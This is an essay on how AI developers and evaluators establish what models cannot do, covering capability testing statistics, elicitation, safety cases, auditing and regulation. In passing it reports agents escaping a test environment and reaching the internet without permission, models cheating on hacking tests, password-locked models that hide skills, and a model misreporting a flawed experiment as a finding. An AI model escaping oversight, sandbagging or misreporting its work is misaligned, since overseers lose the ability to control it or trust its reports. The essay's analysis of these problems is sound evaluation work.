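Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers punish people even for ignorance they are responsible for, as when a man does wrong because he is drunk. By that standard, a developer has a fairly poor excuse for failing to anticipate structural behavior, because it chose the goal and can ask what a capable system might do to reach it. For example, a developer can guess, without knowing a model's weights, that rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings may produce flattery.

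Accidents are a better excuse, but they only excuse a developer for failing to predict the particular accident. A developer who knows that complicated systems fail in unplanned ways can still test widely, monitor its systems and take odd reports seriously. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, had noticed something odd about GPT-4o before its release.

This kind of excuse also stops being valid once the failure is well known. Before February 2025, a company that fine-tuned a model on careless code could reasonably say that nobody expected it to become hostile, and the survey would support that claim. A company that did the same now would be ignoring a well-known result. It also couldn't demand that critics show exactly which questions would go wrong, because the danger is known even though its extent isn't. Even a developer that can't be blamed for missing a failure still didn't know about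 it, so having a valid excuse doesn't make it an authority on its system.

California alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable, but some parts of it were easier to foresee than others. Researchers had known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat to get rewards. In late May, a team at OpenAI had also seen an agent using an unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI has little excuse for leaving its monitors off after that. It has a better excuse for not predicting that hundreds of agents would organize themselves into teams, since Cotra hadn't guessed this even after the company announced the attack.

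## What it takes to know that a system cannot do something

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that its agents escaped from in July, so it had some reason to think they couldn't get out. But it knew only that nobody had found a way out yet. Most claims about what an AI system can't do rest on this kind of evidence. How far to trust them depends on how hard the testers tried and exactly what they claimed.

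### One success and many failures

A model can solve cryptic crosswords if some way of using it leads to success, so a single solved crossword is enough to prove that it can. Proving that it can't would require ruling out every prompt, tool and amount of thinking time that might have worked, and each failure rules out only one way of using the model.

The success has to be genuine. A model that guesses a four-digit PIN on the first try had a one in 10,000 chance and may never do it again. Models also cheat. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute caught GPT-5.4 cheating unprompted in 67 of 475 runs of its hacking tests, and four other models in between 7.8 and 12.6 percent of theirs. A tester can check whether a success was genuine by reading the record of the run, but the record of a failed run doesn't show how untried runs would have gone.

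A single success shows that a system can do a task, but it doesn't rule out the weaker limit that the system can't do it reliably. For example, a model might solve only one crossword in fifty.

### What "cannot" leaves out

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1976 that he could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't, because he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system. He added that he couldn't speak Finnish, so nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. Both statements were true, because the first was only about what his anatomy allowed, while the second also took into account what he had learned.

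A model's weights only partly determine what it can do, and much of the rest depends on whoever is using it. Step-by-step prompts more than tripled PaLM's score on word problems. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong when it answers directly may get it right if it can run code.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports many of these conditions with its results. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At that success rate, a tester who ran one attempt would have a 70 percent chance of seeing the model fail, and a tester who ran three would have a 34 percent chance of seeing only failures.

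AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, so a single success would have been enough to show that a model could. The claim that no model had finished Cooling Tower therefore went out of date without anyone releasing a new model.

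The conditions a claim should cover depend on who will use the model. Customers of a chat service can rewrite their prompts and try again as often as they like, but they can't change the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. A developer that publishes its model's weights and says the model cannot do something is therefore also claiming that other people couldn't cheaply train it to do that.

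Suppose a company announces that its model can't break into a well-defended corporate network. A precise version of the claim might read like this:

> In ten attempts, the March 3 version of the model, with its safeguards off, did not take control of our test network. The model had a command line and standard hacking tools, and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Our testers tried four prompts and did not train the model further. Nobody was defending the network.

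This version is much less reassuring than the announcement, although both could describe the same tests. It is also much harder to refute, because it would still be true if a customer broke into such a network next month with a better prompt, which would prove the announcement false. But it describes only ten past attempts, and customers want to know what could happen next month, so someone still has to argue that the results of those attempts will hold in future use.

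### Three hundred failures

Statistics can supply part of that argument. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95 percent upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1 percent, because if the true rate were any higher, a run of 300 failures would happen less than one time in 20.

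After 300 failures in 300 attempts, a system's true success rate may well be zero, but it could also be just under 1 percent. At that rate, a million attempts would produce nearly 10,000 successes.

| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
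| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Hardly anyone can afford the three million runs in the last row. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to solve AISI's hardest range. At that price, the runs would cost about $500 million.

A low success rate also protects less than it seems to against one persistent person. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most when the person can recognize a success, as a burglar can when a safe opens. Repeated attempts are less useful to a patient who gets a hundred different diagnoses and can't tell which one is right.

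The formula applies only to independent attempts, and testers' attempts often aren't independent. Suppose the 300 attempts used only ten prompts, 30 times each, and success depends entirely on the prompt. The testers then have only ten independent attempts, so the table's first row applies instead of its third. Up to 26 percent of the prompts that people might write could still work.

A worse problem is that the bound covers only attempts like the ones in the test. Suppose the model never succeeds with the tools the testers gave it. After release, one attempt in 1,000 uses a plug-in the testers didn't have, with which the model succeeds 20 percent of the time. A million attempts will then include 1,000 with the plug-in, and about 200 of those will succeed. Three million failures without the plug-in would not have revealed this. People looking for weaknesses make the mismatch as large as they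 can, as KataGo's adversaries did by steering it into positions that ordinary opponents hardly ever produce.

Real conditions can also be harder than the test. AISI notes that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there may still fail against a bank's network. Failures should carry over better, since a model that can't get through an undefended network presumably can't get through a defended one.

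Inferring that a model will do worse on harder tasks from its results on easier ones assumes that tasks people find harder are also harder for the model. The security company Irregular sorts its challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for the older GPT-5.6 Sol of 14 percent on Easy challenges, 15 percent on Medium and 17 percent on Hard. The differences may be noise, but a tester who had tried only the Easy challenges and predicted lower success rates on Medium and Hard would have been wrong. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved an Elite challenge, but that is little evidence about how they would do on other tasks that someone might rate harder than Hard.

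### Trying harder

A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence that it cannot do the task if the testers did their best to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompting, tools or further training, and it makes a large difference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, surveyed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as better prompts, access to tools, and picking the best of several answers. The researchers calculated how much more computing power in training would have given the same improvement. For most of the techniques, it would have taken more than five times as much, and for some, more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

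If those figures are typical, testing a model with plain prompts may in effect be testing one trained with a fifth of the computing power. The company's customers will eventually use the better techniques, including some that nobody has invented yet.

Testers also need to know whether their elicitation works. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues checked this by training models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to bring out the skills without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover them completely. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be less reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which would be the case if a model were better at the task than its testers.

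A model may also do worse in tests than in use, in which case its failures make it seem more limited than it is. Inspecting the network doesn't yet solve this problem, because a component for a skill may exist even if researchers haven't found it.

A careful developer therefore leaves a margin. If it thinks a score of 60 percent on some set of tasks would be dangerous, it might stop saying that the model can't do them once the model scores 30 percent. American rules require most ladders to hold four times their intended load. Step-by-step prompts multiplied PaLM's score on word problems by 3.2, so a fourfold margin would have been large enough there, but not a twofold one. That result covers only one technique on one kind of problem. Engineers have seen a great many ladders break, but nobody has much experience of how far elicitation can raise a given model's scores over several years.

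A developer needs a separate margin for its next model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time within 2.5 million tokens. A task four times as long as today's models can do is two doublings away, which is 16 months by the first estimate and just over nine by the second.

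### Proving a limit

Developers can know some of a system's limits without running trials, because people wrote the parts of the system that set those limits. The tumor classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, so it can't write a letter, whatever scan it is given. A language model that isn't connected to anything can't send an email. Developers' authority here is much like the ladder maker's. But the language model's limit depends on the software around it, and lasts only as long as that software keeps the model isolated.

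Mathematicians have tried to prove limits on the learned part as well. The best-known attempt is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, who argue that no language model can avoid false answers entirely. Their proof uses a trick called diagonalization, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that there are three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
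|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so model A is wrong about question 1, B about question 2 and C about question 3. The same method works for an infinite list of models and questions, as long as a computer program can generate the list. The list can also consist of one model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't help. With a slightly different construction, Xu and colleagues make every model on the list wrong about infinitely many questions.

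The theorem assumes that the model is a computer program that always gives an answer, that each question has exactly one right answer, and that the model learns the truth only from example questions and answers. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers an unfamiliar question never hallucinates. They say the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or other outside source.

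The proof's most important assumption is that the models are fixed first and the "truth" is then defined to contradict them. The proof does not imply that a model must be wrong about rivers or drug doses. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination must be inevitable in the real world too. This seems too quick, since they have shown only that there is some rule for answering questions that each model fails to follow, and that rule may be one nobody would ever ask about.

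One concrete example is the task of listing every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. There are 2ⁿ of these, or more than a billion when *n* is 30. A model whose running time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ must fail once *n* is large enough, because it doesn't have time to write them all down.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a slightly stronger version of the theorem but deny that it matters much in practice. They prove that, with enough training data, the probability that a model hallucinates on the questions it gets can be made as small as you like. They assume that people's questions follow a fixed probability distribution, that the training questions follow the same distribution, and that every answer in the training data is acceptable. Their only assumption about the truth itself is that every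 question has at least one acceptable answer.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on an impractical program that memorizes the training questions and their answers, up to a certain length, and gives an empty reply to everything else. With enough training data, nearly every question it receives will be one it has memorized. This takes a great deal of data, because there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings of letters and spaces alone. They don't suggest that real models need so much, but they show that no method could do much better without further assumptions about language. Trainers also can't say in advance how much data will be enough unless they know something about how long people's questions tend to be.

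Both theorems can be true because a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks. Suppose half of all requests are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on forever. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong is wrong about infinitely many questions but gives a wrong answer only about once in a million requests.

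Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if a real model makes too many things up, its data or its algorithm is to blame. I think they're right, so a developer can't use Xu and colleagues' theorem to excuse a chatbot that invents court cases. But Suzuki and colleagues' own theorem offers customers little reassurance, because it gives no error rate for any existing model and covers only use that resembles the training. It doesn't cover someone deliberately looking for questions that a model gets wrong, because those questions are then no longer rare.

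### How long measured limits last

Because so little can be proved, developers and their customers mostly rely on measured limits, and recent ones haven't lasted long. After models had finished its earlier ranges, AISI spent five months on a harder one called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find. According to Constantin, a security firm helped build Zero Energy and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

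AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. The median time was 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

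The result doesn't prove that a customer could do the same to a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than they should have had. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes "clear limitations against hardened targets," and as far as anyone knows, GPT-5.6 Sol still has them. Nothing here shows that earlier testers were mistaken about that model, but any broader belief that AI systems couldn't get into a hardened network by themselves no longer holds.

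A test also stops showing a model's limits when the model passes all of it. METR measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its tasks included relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. The resulting uncertainty was obvious by March, when *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in mid-January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, but seven weeks later this seemed to her much too low.

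METR has since added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In the rest of the title, the researchers add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and on those it did find limits. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a story in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are good examples of carefully stated limits, because they specify the task and who judged it. They don't imply that models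 lack judgment in general.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the companies' tasks aren't METR's tasks, but these caveats are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap. A model can therefore have a limit at work that it doesn't have on a benchmark, and 27 hours should not be read as the length of job that a company can now hand over.

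The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in an October round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. It calls this "still a failed task" because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

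Epoch's claim covers six named models, a fixed set of tasks and a standard that Epoch already applies to people. The claim can also become outdated. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In one of the failures in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

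### The inability argument

Developers who want to release a model sometimes have to turn evidence like this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have written safety cases for decades. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments available to AI developers into four kinds. The simplest is the inability argument, that the system couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. The others rely on safeguards, on the system's good behavior, or on the advice of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

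Later in 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability argument about hacking. The developer lists the ways in which a model could help cause serious harm and picks test tasks that stand in for them. It then specifies how to run the tests and connects the results to the main claim. In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

1. To cause the harm, the model would need a certain ability.
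2. A model with that ability would succeed at the test tasks, under the test conditions.
3. This model did not succeed at them.
4. Nobody will use the model under conditions that are more favorable than the test's by more than the margin allows.
5. So the model can't cause the harm.

Security experts can debate the first premise by looking for ways to cause the harm without the ability. The third is a matter of record. A developer can do much to make the fourth true by keeping the weights private and limiting what customers can connect to the model, but it loses that control if someone steals the weights.

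The second premise is the weakest. It concerns what would have happened if the model had been able to do the task, which nobody can observe. It fails if the test tasks are bad stand-ins for the ability in question or if the testers didn't find the right prompt. The evidence for it is indirect. Testers may have used the same methods to bring out other skills, as with the password-locked models, or found that extra effort stopped raising the score. If the score is still rising with every budget increase when the money runs out, the testers haven't found the model's limit.

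The task must also be possible, because failure at an impossible task reveals nothing about ability. Many of the agents in OpenAI's July test had been given impossible tasks. Before any model had solved Zero Energy, someone could have suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol failed there because it was impossible too. The newer GPT-6 Astra's success removed most of that doubt and is the best evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the ability.

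Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to become less useful as models improved, and this has already happened for hacking. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's early results were so strong that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time." OpenAI stopped claiming that the model lacked this capability, though it didn't claim that the model had it, and stepped up testing of its safeguards instead.

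The claim that people can't get around those safeguards is also a claim that something can't happen. The evidence for it is mostly that testers have tried and failed, so the same table applies.

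## Who may certify what a system cannot do

A hospital that buys a tumor classifier will rely on somebody's statement of its limits rather than run thousands of trials to find them, so it matters who makes the statement and what happens to them if it is wrong. To certify something is to make a statement that other people may rely on and that the certifier answers for. An engineer who certifies a modified ladder, unlike a salesman who remarks that it looks strong, tells employers how much weight they may put on it, and they can hold her responsible if it buckles under less.

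### From making to certifying

Ladder makers often certify their own ladders, and AI developers do something similar when they publish reports on what their models can't do. But the following argument concludes that making a thing doesn't entitle anyone to certify its limits:

1. Whoever certifies a limit invites other people to act as if the system can't do something under stated conditions.
2. Nobody should invite this without good evidence that the system can't do it.
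3. Making a system doesn't supply that evidence, which comes from examining the finished system.
4. Examining a system well enough takes access to it and the competence to test it.
5. People who can't repeat the examination need a reason to believe that the examiner would have reported a bad result, and the usual reason is that the examiner is independent of the developer.
6. They also need someone who has to explain the result and faces consequences if it was careless.
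7. So the entitlement to certify a limit rests on access, competence, independence and accountability.

The first premise only spells out the definition. The second is about what people should do, so it can be true even though many don't do it, including the sellers who falsely labeled their ladders as meeting the European standard. A more serious objection is that governments often have to decide about a system before anyone has good evidence of its limits. They do, but they can permit a system without certifying what it cannot do. A regulator can allow a release because the benefits seem worth the risk, while admitting that nobody knows whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

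The third premise has exceptions, because people design some limits directly, such as the tumor classifier's inability to write letters. But anyone who reads the code can certify those limits too, whether or not they wrote it.

Refuting a certificate that a model cannot do something takes much less access than supporting one. A user with a chat account can refute it by getting the model to do the thing once. Supporting it may require a version of the model without safeguards, permission to train it further, and the records of earlier tests. If Lo is right that insiders understand a model no better than outsiders with equal access, an outsider who gets all of this can certify the model's limits as well as the developer can.

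There may be limits that nobody is competent to certify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about this that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If she's right, an honest auditor will sometimes have to decline to certify a limit, and the developer should decline too.

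Independence matters less when other people can check the evidence. A computer-checked proof is equally good whoever publishes it. Independence matters most for tests of a secret model, because readers can't repeat them and may not see the results.

The sixth premise draws on the concept of accountability from public administration. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Mark Bovens's definition, under which people are accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, that can question them, judge them and perhaps impose consequences. Accountability gives the certifier a reason to be careful and gives injured people someone to pursue, but it doesn't make a certificate true. A test report whose issuer disclaims all responsibility isn't a certificate, though it may be excellent evidence.

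### Purpose and capability in the EU AI Act

European law lets the developer decide what a system is for, but not what it can do. The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (usually the developer), including the context and conditions of use in the provider's documentation. An intended purpose is therefore close to a use plan with legal force.

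*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) explains that a stand-alone system counts as high-risk if its intended purpose, as the provider describes it, is on a list that includes biometric identification, education, law enforcement and border control. Providers can't escape their duties by describing a high-risk system narrowly, because they must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Someone else can also take over the provider's role. Screening job applicants is on the list, so if the hotel manager changed her complaint-sorting prompt to rank applicants, the hotel could acquire a provider's duties.

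Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show, through a process called conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can go through the procedure for that product. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Assessment by a "notified body," an outside organization approved by a government, is mainly for biometric systems whose providers haven't fully applied the official technical standards. A provider that passes puts the CE mark on its product.

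So the developer often certifies its own system, though it can be fined for errors. It certifies only that the system suits its intended purpose, so a conformity assessment of the tumor classifier would not establish what else the network could detect in a scan.

This approach doesn't work for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on those with "high-impact capabilities," which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider who argues that its model is an exception must produce evidence, and the European Commission decides. Providers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

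The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, appeared in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible, but it means that when competent auditors are scarce, only the developer evaluates the model.

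The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Developers as witnesses

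Developers, outside auditors, governments and the organizations that use a system could each certify its limits. None of them has everything the argument requires.

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Nearly complete | High | None | To courts, regulators and investors |
| Outside auditors | What the developer allows | High but scarce | Depends on who pays and who grants access | Mostly their reputation |
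| Governments | What the law compels or the developer allows | Varies widely | Free of the developer, but not of politics | To voters and courts |
| Deployers and users | Their own use of the system | High about the use, low about the model | Fairly good, until they have paid for the system | To their own customers or patients |

A developer's system card is a form of what philosophers call testimony, in which people learn something by being told it. Hearers usually need the speaker to be both competent and sincere. Developers are more competent than anyone else to describe their models, and they sometimes disclose things that don't benefit them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic revealed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz came to think better of such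 reports because they contain alarming information that the company didn't have to publish.

Courts have traditionally given extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, and it makes sense to read system cards the same way, trusting an admission of a fault more than a reassurance. Claims of impressive capabilities are harder to judge by this rule, because a company may enjoy announcing that its model is dangerously good at something. But one demonstration can confirm such a claim, while hardly anyone outside the company can confirm that a model is unable to do something.

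The classifier gap also counts against developers, since Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe." Mowshowitz's good opinion depends on his stated assumption that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers of a system card can't check.

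Even a sincere and competent developer can reason badly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's previous risk report on automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

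### Auditors and who pays them

An outside auditor can catch mistakes like these, but the company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the firms that measured their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

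The lesson applies only partly to AI. The researchers in Gujarat could recheck an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again, but rechecking an AI auditor's work requires access to the same model and records. The developer therefore has influence over the auditor even if it doesn't pay the auditor.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The company announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to its information similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

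This was an improvement on METR's earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

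METR's larger investigation concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that the company reaches when AI helps double the pace at which its models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that doubling means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling, and AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it. A company that says it is below the threshold is in effect stating a limit, that its models can't yet speed up research that much.

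Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

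METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, so the public statement of "less than two" was literally true. But "about two" would have been more informative for such an uncertain estimate, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

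METR then made its own estimate for October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, they didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so they examined Anthropic's measurements of its models more than the models themselves.

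The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" and said 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

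A reader with only these figures couldn't tell whether the pace had doubled. METR had more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted evidence.

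Anthropic has a safety reason as well as a commercial one for withholding the evidence. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it is dangerous too. This justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it from others who might check METR's interpretation. A second team of evaluators, or a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, could examine the same files without disclosing them to competitors.

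An auditor that takes no payment can still have a lot to lose by displeasing the company it reviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the work. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

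Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising what it told investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its October 26 filing, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

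A day earlier, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had concluded from the public version of METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

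Anthropic had the institutional authority to decide whether it had met its own threshold. It probably also had the best evidence, but METR had seen enough of that evidence to correct the company's public account of it. The statement in the filing comes closest to a certificate, because US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a registration statement once it takes effect. This legal risk may have encouraged candor, since Anthropic made its frankest admission, that it had missed an acceleration before, in the filing. However, the law protects people who lose money on shares and does nothing for people harmed by the company's models.

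### Governments and the American proposals

A government could fill some of these gaps. It can compel a company to hand over evidence, protect trade secrets by law, and punish false statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and says that Congress should want to see METR's full report. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

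Governments' main weakness as certifiers is that few of them employ people who can test a leading model. Britain, with its AI Security Institute, is an exception. The European AI Office gets technical assistance from METR, which gets access and free computing from AI companies. When a few specialists advise everyone, a government's assessment may add little independent evidence. Officials may also want to approve a product for political reasons, for example because a rival country has one like it.

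The United States has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so it is hard to know how useful an early audit will be.

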